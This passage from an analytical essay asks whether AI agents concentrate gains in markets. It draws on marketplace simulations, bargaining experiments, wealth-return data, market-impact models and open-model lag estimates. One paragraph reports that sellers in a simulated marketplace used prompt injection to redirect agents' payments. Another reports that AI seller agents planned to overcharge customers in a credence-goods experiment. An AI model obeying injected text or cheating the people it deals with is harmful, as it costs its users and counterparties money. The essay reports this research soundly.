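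But efficiency measures only the total surplus, and prices determine how it is divided. Suppose both desks sell for $70. Tom, who would pay up to $100, gains $30, and so does Maria, who would accept as little as $40. If Tom's agent instead gets Maria's desk for $45 before her agent has seen any other bids, he gains $55 and she gains $5. The market is 100% efficient in both cases. A good auction can therefore make stupid agents productive as a group without protecting any of them from a clever one. In Gode and Sunder's markets, individual profits were further from the theoretical prediction with random traders than with students, so intelligence seems to have affected the split more than the total.

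Where people miss out on large gains from trade, a capable agent may help others as well as its user. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three and could let an AI delegate take their turns. Groups without AI had reached only 54% of the maximum gain. About half of the improvement from delegates went to players who hadn't used one, because the delegates proposed better trades. The improvement is uncertain, though (p = 0.10 after correcting for multiple comparisons).

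### Searching for a restaurant

People usually shop by searching, asking questions, getting offers and picking one, rather than through double auctions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated this kind of shopping from start to finish. AI agents for up to 100 customers looked for Mexican restaurants or contractors among up to 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent could search, send messages and pay, and a business's agent could answer questions and send a priced proposal.

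Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or live music. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If the items cost $15 on average, a customer who paid $13 at a suitable restaurant gained $17, while one who paid $11 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they wanted lost $11.

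When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did worse but still beat a simple rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right menu. The small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b did better than GPT-4o in the restaurant market. Another small open-weight model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes stopped before paying or bought things indiscriminately. Differences between the agents' results came mostly from how well they found the right seller, and hardly at all from haggling.

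Most of the agents contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found, although in theory an agent that collects fifty quotes at once should keep sellers from exploiting search costs. Longer lists also made the agents' choices worse. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter an agent's working memory and bring in poor early offers. That would be a small-scale version of the congestion that Shahidi and colleagues expect in whole markets.

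Poor early offers matter because agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, doing so 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10 to 30 times advantage. In the mildest case, though, the advantage was 4.5 times, with GPT-4.1 choosing the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

Taking the first offer hurts the customer only if a later one is better. If the first restaurant charges $15 and the third $12, the customer pays $3 extra, and the third restaurant has no reason to keep its price low. The argument that competition removes bargaining advantages depends on somebody comparing prices. When agents take the first offer, a seller may gain more by responding faster than by making a better offer.

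Some businesses in the simulation also cheated by inventing awards and reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or using prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the AI that reads it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and a small Qwen model, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the cheating business. So in a market with dishonest sellers, someone with a weak agent can lose the whole purchase price rather than just a few percent of it. These models are all more than a year old, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but repeating the tests with current models would be cheap.

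### An agent that can take every job

Suppose Maria is the best-rated bicycle mechanic in town and can repair three bicycles a day. Her fourth customer that day goes to Tom, who gets paid and earns a review. Now suppose Maria and Tom translate contracts instead, and AI agents do the work. Maria can run another copy of her agent for the fourth customer, so Tom's agent gets neither the customer nor the review.

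Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, studied this with AI-Work, a simulated freelance market. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Clients can't observe skill directly. They see a public reputation for each type of task, and the market ranks bids by

$$\text{score}=\frac{q^{\,1-w}}{x^{\,w}}$$

plus some random noise. Here $q$ is the agent's reputation between 0 and 1, $x$ is its price as a share of the client's budget, and $w$ is the weight on price, normally 0.4.

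When each agent could take on many jobs at once, the agents with the best reputations won a disproportionate share. The effect was strongest when the jobs were alike. In a market of 100 agents, the Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of task and 0.24 with 64 types. The coefficient would also be 0.70 if 30 agents shared all the work equally and the other 70 had none, and 0.24 if 76 agents shared it equally.

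The agents in this test chose at random, much like Gode and Sunder's traders, so the inequality came from how the market worked rather than from some agents outwitting others. Public reputations directed jobs to agents that could accept nearly all of them.

Variety helped because AI-Work records a separate reputation for each type of task, which lets different agents lead in different niches. Variety may help less with real AI agents, because a general-purpose model that is good at translation is probably also good at bookkeeping and contract review, and could lead in many niches at once.

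Chiu and colleagues also had eight language models and two simple programs compete for 16 jobs a round, with a limit of three jobs each. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, took 15% of the market by bidding only 55% of clients' budgets on average. GPT-5 took 14% and the weakest model 4%. The limit capped each agent at about 19% of the jobs, which probably held the leaders back.

### Identical sellers and unequal sales

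Sales can concentrate even when all the sellers are equally capable. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran small markets in which four sellers and four buyers all used GPT-5.1. The service resembled car repair, where the seller knows whether the customer needs the cheap fix or the expensive one, but the customer doesn't. They compared the results with those from an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with human participants. The table covers 16-round markets with no rules against fraud, in which buyers couldn't recognise a seller from one round to the next. Profits are per round, in the experiment's currency.

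| Sellers | Buyers per active seller | Price paid | Profit per seller | Profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.35 | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| AI with no stated goal | 3.0 | 4.66 | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| AI told to maximise its own payoff | 3.2 | 3.95 | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| AI told to care only about fairness | 3.9 | 4.37 | −0.01 | 5.55 |

Human buyers spread out across sellers, while the AI buyers looked mainly at prices and clustered around the same seller. The count covers each round separately, so different sellers may have won different rounds, which would be much less worrying than one seller winning them all.

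Concentrated sales came with lower prices, and buyers did better than in the human markets. But the table exaggerates the shift in earnings from sellers to buyers, because human sellers without customers received a consolation payment of 1.6 a round, while AI sellers without customers received nothing. From trade alone, the average human seller earned about 1.5 a round, less than the 2.04 of an AI seller with no stated goal. Only about a quarter of those AI sellers had any customers in a given round, so those that did earned about 8 each, compared with about 3 for a human seller with customers.

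Despite the low prices, AI sellers with no stated goal planned to cheat nearly every customer who needed the expensive fix by using the cheap one. Human sellers cheated this way 73% of the time. Telling the AI sellers to care only about fairness reduced their rate to about 2% and eliminated their profits.

### The people who write the instructions

If one sentence can change an agent's behaviour that much, the person who writes the instructions may matter as much as the model. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Each person wrote instructions for both the buyer and the seller, and could rehearse as often as they liked. Bonuses rose with the surplus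 their agents won, so everyone had the same goal.

The results still varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Many negotiations ended in an even split, and many others in zero gain. The agents didn't know who had written their instructions, but the writers' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation. A numerical summary of the instructions' text explained 63%. Better models didn't make much difference. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own goals "machine fluency", and suggests that differences in it could become a new source of inequality.

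In Anthropic's Project Deal, by contrast, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no clear effect, and in its sequel the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Two differences help reconcile these findings with the earlier ones. Anthropic's participants answered Claude's questions for a few minutes, and a good interview leaves less room for people to differ than writing instructions from scratch does. An instruction to be aggressive also changes an agent's tone more than its strategy, while a playbook can set an opening price, a pace of concessions and a point to walk away.

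Two other experiments suggest that agents' instructions affect how well they do. In AI-Work, Chiu and colleagues prompted some agents to assess how competitive they were, keep track of rivals and plan ahead. These agents won 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% for agents that ran the same GPT-5 model with a standard prompt. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT held a contest in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI agents, which then took part in over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the resulting paper, reports that warm agents did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, but dominance was associated with long conversations, which more often ended without a deal.

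Machine fluency may not stay valuable for long. A good prompt is a page of text that anyone can copy, and a company can build it into its product. Agents could also interview the people they represent, as Claude did in Project Deal, so those people wouldn't need to write a playbook. For now, machine fluency probably favours people who already know how to negotiate and have time to test their instructions.

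### Rules that change the size of an advantage

The weight that a market puts on reputation determines how hard it is for a newcomer to compete. Under AI-Work's scoring rule, a newcomer with reputation $q_n$ matches an incumbent with reputation $q_i$ by charging this fraction of the incumbent's price:

$$\left(\frac{q_n}{q_i}\right)^{\frac{1-w}{w}}$$

Suppose a newcomer and an incumbent do equally good work, but the newcomer starts with an average reputation of 0.6 and the incumbent has 0.86. At the normal weight on price of 0.4, the newcomer has to charge 42% less to compete. At a weight of 0.9, a 4% discount is enough, and at 0.1 the newcomer would have to work almost for free.

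How quickly old jobs stop counting toward reputation also matters. AI-Work gives the most weight to recent jobs, so after five jobs at the incumbent's standard, the newcomer needs a discount of only about 4% at the normal weight. A website that ranks sellers by their total number of good reviews would keep newcomers behind for much longer, so giving everyone the best agent would close the capability gap without removing the incumbent's advantage.

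Publishing prices moves money from agents to clients. When AI-Work's agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut one another, and late in the simulation winning bids averaged 61% of clients' budgets, compared with 71% when prices weren't published. The agents also had less incentive to train. Paying for quality instead of paying a flat fee roughly doubled the benefit to clients.

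Letting buyers identify sellers is a less reliable remedy. In Erlei and Meub's unregulated markets, it raised buyers' total earnings from $103 to $184 when sellers had no stated goal, but cut them from $160 to $55 when sellers were told to maximise their own payoff. Reputation can deter cheating only if buyers stop returning to sellers who cheat, and these buyers kept returning as long as the price was low. Making sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem worked better. In single-round markets, every buyer took part under this rule, while most stayed away without it.

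The bias towards first offers looks easier to fix. A marketplace could hold all proposals for a minute and then release them together, which would remove the reward for speed. The delay would matter very little to someone ordering dinner.

### Entry, learning and real budgets

None of these simulations lets new sellers enter or failing ones leave. In Erlei and Meub's markets, some sellers followed an instruction to maximise the joint payoff and lost money on average over all 16 rounds. A real company would run out of money and close, and its rivals could then raise their prices. Entry usually lowers prices, since a new seller can copy a winner's software and undercut it.

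Learning could also shrink or widen the gap. In Magentic Marketplace, an agent that bought a bad meal had no chance to avoid the restaurant next time. Agents that remember past purchases could get better at comparing offers, which would weaken the fastest seller's advantage. But a large platform's agents would see far more deals than one household's agent, so they might learn faster.

Adding real budgets to AI-Work would probably favour the rich. It leaves out the cost of computing, and its agents can't spend their earnings on a better model. If running an agent cost money, a 42% discount would be an investment in reputation, which a large company could afford more easily than a freelancer who lives on the income from those jobs. The cost of running copies would also limit how many jobs one agent could take, but it would least limit owners who could pay for the computing power in advance.

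## Investors' returns and the limits set by market depth

Real investors reinvest their winnings every year, which the simulated agents can't do. Tax records show how much investors' returns differ and whether the same people keep earning higher returns, as step 3 requires.

### Twelve years of Norwegian tax records

Norway taxes wealth, so its tax authority collects yearly figures on what people own and owe, mostly from banks and other third parties. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used these records from 2004 to 2015 to calculate each person's yearly return on net worth, which is what they own minus what they owe.

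Returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points when everyone counted equally and 8.6 points when people were weighted by wealth. The wealth-weighted average return after inflation was 3.8%.

Richer people also earned higher returns. At the 90th percentile of net worth, the average return was 18 points a year higher than at the 10th percentile, or 10 points higher after tax. Much of the gap comes from debt. Norwegians at the 10th percentile owe about $32,000 more than they own, and the interest pushes their return well below zero. On financial wealth alone, which includes deposits, shares and funds, the average return rises by only 1.6 points, from −0.4% at the 10th percentile to 1.2% at the 90th.

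To separate luck from lasting differences, Fagereng and colleagues compared each person's returns across the years. They allowed for age, wealth, the year, the mix of assets and debts, and how strongly those assets moved with the market. These factors explained 33% of the variation in returns on net worth. Adding a separate average for each person raised that share to 50%, so some people persistently earn higher returns than others with similar portfolios. The table shows how large these lasting differences are.

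| What people own or owe | Average yearly return or cost after inflation | Standard deviation of lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| Net worth | 3.8% | 6.0 points |
| Financial wealth | 1.1% | 1.3 points |
| Private businesses | 10.4% | 50 points |
| Debt | 2.4% | 2.0 points |

The figure for net worth falls to 5.2 points after a correction for the small number of years, close to the five points in Wossnig's main simulation. The figure for private businesses is harder to believe, because knowing who owned the business raised the explained share of the variation only from about 1% to 8%, which leaves most of an owner's result in a given year unexplained.

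### What remains after risk

People who take more risk usually earn more on average, which isn't evidence of skill. Fagereng and colleagues found that returns on financial wealth still rose with wealth after they adjusted for the volatility of each person's returns. They also found lasting differences between people's returns on bank deposits small enough for the government to insure in full, which carry no risk. Those differences had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points.

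That last figure seems high, given that returns on all safe assets together had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points when weighted by wealth. The variation between banks, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, is probably a better guide to what a depositor could gain by paying attention. Better-educated people tended to use the banks that paid more.

Bach, Calvet and Sodini did a similar exercise in 2018 and concluded that the higher expected returns of the wealthy are mostly a reward for risk. Their disagreement with Fagereng and colleagues is partly about method. Bach, Calvet and Sodini used a standard pricing model that assigns the same expected return to everyone who holds an asset, so their estimates leave out any gain from buying at better moments. Fagereng and colleagues used the returns people actually earned, which reflect good timing but also luck. Both groups agree that risk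 explains a lot.

### Skill, scale and private businesses

Lasting differences in skill at financial investing look modest. An investor one standard deviation above average in skill earns 1.3 percentage points more a year. If a group with 10% of all wealth earned 6.3% a year while everyone else earned 5%, it would need about 180 years to own half of all wealth.

Some of the gap between investors' returns comes from mistakes that an ordinary AI agent could prevent. Norwegian households' shares earned 5.4 percentage points a year more than safe assets, while the whole market earned 11.2 points more, because households bought near the peak in 2008 and 2009 and sold near the bottom. An agent could help these people without beating the market, by stopping them from panicking or by moving their savings to a bank that pays more interest. For someone with the median $14,000 in safe assets, an extra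 0.9 points of interest is worth about $125 a year.

Returns also depend on scale, because many banks pay higher rates on larger balances. Doubling a deposit raised its return by about a quarter of a percentage point. Larger depositors would still earn more if everyone had the same agent.

Returns vary most for private businesses, which about 13% of Norwegians own wholly or partly. The average return was 10.4%, but the median was 0.5%, and the top tenth of returns were above 36%. These figures are weighted by wealth and depend on estimates of what unlisted companies are worth. A different valuation method lowered returns at the very top of the wealth distribution.

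This gives some support to Trammell and Patel's view that private investments drive the gap in returns. However, many of the Norwegian owners are entrepreneurs, so their returns reflect their skill at running a business as well as their access to a good investment. An outsider who could buy into every private company in Norway would earn the average return, not the returns of the best owners.

### How an order moves the price

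Human investors earned these returns, and a much better AI trader might have a much larger edge. But to profit from an edge, the trader has to buy or sell, and this moves the price. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) gives the standard model of price impact. In it, one trader knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. Market makers take the other side of all these trades and set the price.

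Market makers see only the total order, so they can't tell whether a purchase comes from someone who knows something. They protect themselves by raising the price a little for every extra share that people want to buy. If the informed trader orders $x$ shares and the noise traders order $u$, the price moves from $p_0$ to

$$p = p_0 + \lambda(x+u)$$

Market depth is $1/\lambda$, the number of shares it takes to move the price by a dollar. If the true value is $v$, the informed trader can expect to make $x(v-p_0-\lambda x)$, which is largest at

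$$x=\frac{v-p_0}{2\lambda}$$

At that size, the order moves the price halfway to the true value on average. Competition between market makers leaves them with no profit, and this determines the depth:

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}$$

Here $\sigma_v$ is the typical size of the private news and $\sigma_u$ is the typical amount of noise trading.

Suppose private news typically changes a share's value by $2, and noise traders typically buy or sell 10,000 shares. Each share bought then raises the price by a hundredth of a cent. Tom learns that a share trading at $50 is really worth $52. His best order is 10,000 shares, which raises the price to $51 on average and earns him $10,000. If he ordered 20,000 shares, the price would go to $52 and he would earn nothing.

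Averaged over all the news he might get, Tom's profit is $\sigma_v\sigma_u/2$, which doesn't depend on his wealth. A billionaire with the same news would place the same order and make the same $10,000. This counts against the idea that the rich can multiply a trading advantage simply by putting more money behind it.

The informed trader's profit comes from the noise traders. If they trade twice as much, the market becomes twice as deep and the informed trader earns twice as much.

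### The square-root rule

In Kyle's model, an order four times as large moves the price four times as far, but on real exchanges impact grows roughly with the square root of order size, so the price moves only about twice as far.

In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) tested the square-root law on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, using records of every trading account from 2012 to 2019. They measured how price impact grew with order size in 2,299 datasets on frequently traded shares. A square root corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, and they found an average of 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting a small bias in their method. The exponent was also close to 0.5 for individual traders, whatever their strategy.

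A simple version of the rule shows how much money an edge can absorb. Let $\sigma$ be the share's daily volatility, the typical size of its daily price change, and let $q$ be the order as a fraction of the volume $V$ traded in a day. If the cost of impact is $\sigma\sqrt q$ and the trader's edge is $e$, the profit is

$$qV\,(e-\sigma\sqrt q)$$

Suppose volatility is 2%, the edge is 0.5%, and people trade $1 billion of the share each day.

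| Order | Share of daily volume | Impact cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.5% | 0.14% | $17,900 |
| $10 million | 1% | 0.20% | $30,000 |
| $27.8 million | 2.8% | 0.33% | $46,300 |
| $40 million | 4% | 0.40% | $40,000 |
| $62.5 million | 6.25% | 0.50% | $0 |

Profit peaks at an order of $27.8 million, about 2.8% of daily volume, so a trader with more money than that gains nothing by putting the rest into this share. Even if the same opportunity came up on all 250 trading days of the year, the trader would make about $11.6 million, which is a 42% return on $27.8 million but only 4.2% on $278 million.

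More skill helps far more than more money. The best order and the profit it earns are

$$q^*=\frac{4e^2}{9\sigma^2},\qquad \text{maximum profit}=\frac{4e^3}{27\sigma^2}\,V$$

If the edge doubles to 1%, the best order is four times as large and each dollar in it earns twice as much after costs, so the maximum profit is eight times as large, about $370,000. Halving the edge cuts the maximum profit to an eighth. A modest capability gap between two AI traders could therefore lead to very unequal profits, even though neither can make good use of unlimited capital.

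### How far the example holds

The exact figures depend on the multiplier in front of $\sigma\sqrt q$, which the example sets to 1. In Tokyo it averaged 0.84 across shares and 1.5 across traders. At 0.84 the most profitable order is 3.9% of daily volume, and at 1.5 it is 1.2%. Doubling the edge multiplies the maximum profit by eight in either case.

However, the eightfold gain assumes that nobody reacts to the trader's improvement. In Kyle's model, market makers know roughly how good the informed trader's information is. If the news is typically twice as important, they make the price react twice as strongly to orders, and expected profit only doubles. A new AI trader's gain is probably closer to eightfold at first, while other traders don't know how good the AI is, and closer to twofold once they do.

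Traders can also spread their money over many shares. Someone with a 0.5% edge every day in each of 500 shares like this one could make about $5.8 billion a year on $13.9 billion of capital. That edge is wildly optimistic, but the calculation shows that traders can make great fortunes despite limited market depth, though those fortunes can't keep growing at the same rate forever. An AI could raise the limit by finding new opportunities in more markets, but not by putting more money into the same opportunities.

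Market depth restricts long-term investors much less. If an investor correctly judges that a company is worth 10% more than its price, the same formula gives a best order of about 11 days' trading volume and a profit of $370 million. The exact figures aren't reliable for an order that large, but the direction makes sense because an investor with a large edge can move the price a lot and still profit. People who already own a company also don't have to move its price to benefit when it grows.

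### Funds with more money than ideas

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) explains how skilled investors can exist even though hardly any mutual funds keep beating the market. In its model, managers differ in skill, and the cost of using that skill rises with the size of the fund, because large trades move prices and a manager has only so many good ideas. Competing investors put money into funds whose past returns suggest skill, until each fund is so large that they can expect only the market return.

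Suppose a manager could beat the market by 4% a year with a very small fund, and every extra $1 billion lowers that margin by one percentage point. The manager charges a 1% annual fee. Investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $3 billion. At that size, it beats the market by 1% before the fee and only matches it after the fee. The manager collects $30 million a year.

The manager can do better by actively investing only $2 billion, the amount that earns the largest total gain over the market, which is 2%, or $40 million. Investors will then let the fund grow to $4 billion, with the other $2 billion tracking the market. The 1% fee on the whole fund comes to $40 million, so the manager collects the entire gain and investors still get only the market return.

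Managers may be skilled even if their investors see no lasting outperformance, because the managers may keep what their skill earns. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles what happens when a fund's own returns, rather than new money, push it away from its best size. That matters for predicting returns, but probably less for who receives the gain. If AI produced a trading edge, its owner could charge outside investors enough to take nearly all of the benefit, so being rich enough to buy into the fund wouldn't be much of an advantage.

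Some quantitative funds, which trade using computer models, go further and refuse outside money. Renaissance Technologies closed its Medallion fund to new outside investors in 1993 and later returned the money of those who remained. The fund also pays out its profits instead of reinvesting them. If a fund could keep reinvesting at 40% a year, $10 billion would grow to more than $8 trillion in 20 years, and no fund has come close to that size.

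Even a small edge can be valuable to such a firm. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, said the firm was right 50.75% of the time. If the typical win and the typical loss were both 1% of the amount traded, the edge would be 0.015% per trade. A firm needs a huge number of trades to make a fortune from that edge, and each must be small or cheap enough that its impact on the price doesn't cancel the gain.

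### Races worth two pounds

High-speed trading is a useful test of the claim that AI agents could use speed to turn tiny advantages into fortunes. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price may remain on others for an instant, and the first trader to reach them can trade at that price. Everyone can see the opportunity, so who gets the trade depends almost entirely on speed.

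*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. It used every message that traders sent over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to trade or to cancel an offer. These messages show who lost as well as who won, while ordinary trading data records only the winners.

- A share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day on average.
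- Most often, the winner beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.
- The races made up about 22% of the trading volume in FTSE 100 shares.
- The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money.
- Three firms won about 55% of races, and six firms won 82%.

That comes to roughly £1,000 a day for each stock. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake across the world's stock markets. If the top six firms everywhere won the same proportion as in London, they would together take about $4 billion a year before equipment costs.

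These profits are very concentrated, but they can't compound for long. A firm that already wins nearly every race can't double its winnings by doubling its capital, because the number of outdated offers stays the same. The firms also spend part of their profits on competing for speed, using computers next to the exchange and microwave links between cities. Greater intelligence helps little in the race itself, because a language model that takes even a thousandth of a second to respond is too slow to win.

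The concentration also depends on a rule that exchanges could change. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. If they instead collected orders briefly and processed them together, traders would no longer win by being a few millionths of a second faster. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these speed races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

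### AI agents with brokerage accounts

In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents that trade shares for them. Semafor's *Robinhood allows users to use AI agents to trade stocks* describes this as a way for ordinary customers to compete more closely with institutions. Customers can use models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the agent can spend only the money in a separate account. Robinhood plans to add cryptocurrency, futures and other products. According to The Daily Upside's *Robinhood's New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors*, Interactive Brokers launched a more cautious version, in which Claude writes the instructions but the customer must review every order.

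Access to an agent is therefore no longer much of a barrier, at least for people with a brokerage account and some savings, but the agents may not make them money. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026) points out that most people who trade individual shares lose money or underperform, and an agent that helps them trade more won't necessarily improve their results.

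The financial adviser Alex Caswell told The Daily Upside that if everyone asks the same tool the same broad questions, any advantage will quickly decay. The square-root example supports this. Suppose several traders have the same 0.5% edge in the same share, and each chooses the most profitable order given what the others are doing.

| Traders with the same edge | Combined profit | Profit for each |
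|---|---|---|
| 1 | $46,300 | $46,300 |
| 2 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 | $13,500 | $1,350 |
| 100 | $1,540 | $15 |

A hundred agents with the same good idea make almost nothing from it, unless they learn to collude by trading less. Their orders push the asset's price close to its true value, which mainly helps whoever is selling. An edge that comes with a popular AI model is therefore worth much less than the same edge held by one firm.

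Crowding can also be dangerous. *AI代理炒股可自主下单 投资者高枕无忧？* (孙, 2026), a commentary in China's Economic Daily, cites a warning from the International Monetary Fund and others that agents with similar models, prompts and data could all trade the same way and make markets more volatile. A crash caused by such agents would probably hurt their users more than people with enough money to wait for prices to recover.

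### Results with real money

There is little good evidence on how AI traders perform. 孙 says that no research has shown that AI improves investment returns, and describes an October 2025 test in which an outside organisation had six leading AI models invest real money. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. If each result had been an independent coin flip, the chance of so few profits would be less than one in 3,000.

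But the results weren't independent, because the same few models traded repeatedly and one bad stretch in the market could have hurt many of the results at once. It is also hard to say how much of the loss came from the models' trading decisions without the returns of a simple index fund over the same period. The test is decent evidence that general-purpose models in 2025 weren't brilliant traders. It is weak evidence about the best models now, because all six models tested are more than a year old and AI is improving quickly.

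Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) reports on Americans who write trading algorithms with AI and hand their portfolios over to agents. Stories like this are common. They show that people are trying AI trading but not that it is profitable, because someone whose agent has doubled their money is much more likely to talk about it than someone whose agent has lost half. Brokers could show whether their own customers profit by publishing the returns of all agent accounts after costs, including the accounts that customers closed.

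Professionals have used automated trading for much longer, and Semafor reports that institutions have recently been investing in agents too. Their results are even harder to judge. A firm whose AI had found a real edge would want to keep it secret, because imitators would quickly destroy its value, as the table above shows. The lack of published successes is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Professionals also have advantages that a customer can't get by connecting a chatbot to a brokerage account, such as private data, cheaper trading and staff who test each strategy before risking money.

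Ordinary investors' agents could make professional traders richer. Robinhood earns money when it executes trades, so it benefits if agents trade often, as the adviser Matt Chancey told The Daily Upside. If those agents have no information that isn't already reflected in prices, they are noise traders, and in Kyle's model doubling noise trading doubles informed traders' profit. But agents could also reduce that profit. Kyle (2023), in *Market Microstructure Invariance*, notes that the noise traders in his original model could halve their losses by spreading their orders over a very short time. An AI agent could do that easily, and it could save its owner even more by buying and holding an index fund.

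## How fast AI capability spreads

A trading edge loses most of its value once many AI agents share it, so the benefit of having a capability first depends largely on how long the lead lasts. The easiest lead to measure is that of the best models companies sell over the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Current estimates range from about three to ten months, depending on who measures it and with which tests.

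### Months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

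Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The gap can then grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Lags measured at launch, which Raschka puts at roughly two to six months for several flagship models, therefore make open models look a little closer than they usually are.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by an average of four months across every day from January to late May 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. But the newer test is lenient. Epoch recalculates the models' scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's score has to be higher outright, the lag grows to six months.

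The measured delay also depends on the benchmark, because developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a delay of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Delays also differ between skills. Across the 18 measures in Doubleword's *Prediction*, the average delay stayed just under five months, but the delay in coding shrank from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others grew somewhat. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and six to seven for cybersecurity. The British government's AI safety institute found a delay of four to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

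None of these estimates covers bargaining. Haggling with a stranger over a used car is probably more like a private benchmark than a public one, so a delay of more than six months is plausible.

### What a point is worth

Epoch's estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which says how quickly scores on it rise with capability. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known results, using

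$$\text{score of } m \text{ on } b=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models' capability scores can be compared even if the models have never taken the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary. GPT-5 has 150 points, the first version of GPT-4 has about 126, and GPT-5.5 has about 158.

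In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight model scored on average 8 points below the best model of any kind on Epoch AI's scale, with a margin of error from 7 to 11. Nobody has converted these points into dollars, but two of the bargaining experiments allow a rough comparison because they used models about that far apart. In Project Deal, Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9 points) earned sellers about 13% more than Claude Haiku 4.5 (143.1). In Liang and Xu's negotiations, replacing GPT-5-mini (145.6) with GPT-5.2 (153.7) gained about 9 percentage points of the surplus.

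So a person who used the best open model to bargain against the best closed one last spring might have been at about the same disadvantage as the people with weaker agents in those experiments. This is a guess based on two pairs of models, and bargaining skill is partly separate from general capability, but it suggests that a few months' delay isn't negligible.

### The same delay can mean a bigger gap

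The gap in points is roughly the delay multiplied by how fast the best models improve. By Epoch's count in September 2026, the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a six-month delay means a gap of about 7 points, which would double to 14 if the top score rose by 28 points a year.

This assumes that the followers speed up as well. If the leaders speed up to 28 points a year and the followers stay at 14, a gap of 7 points grows to 21 after a year, and the delay grows from six months to nine.

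At least one leader seems to have sped up that much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that's right, having the best model helps a company build the next one, which is step 4 of the argument applied to AI developers.

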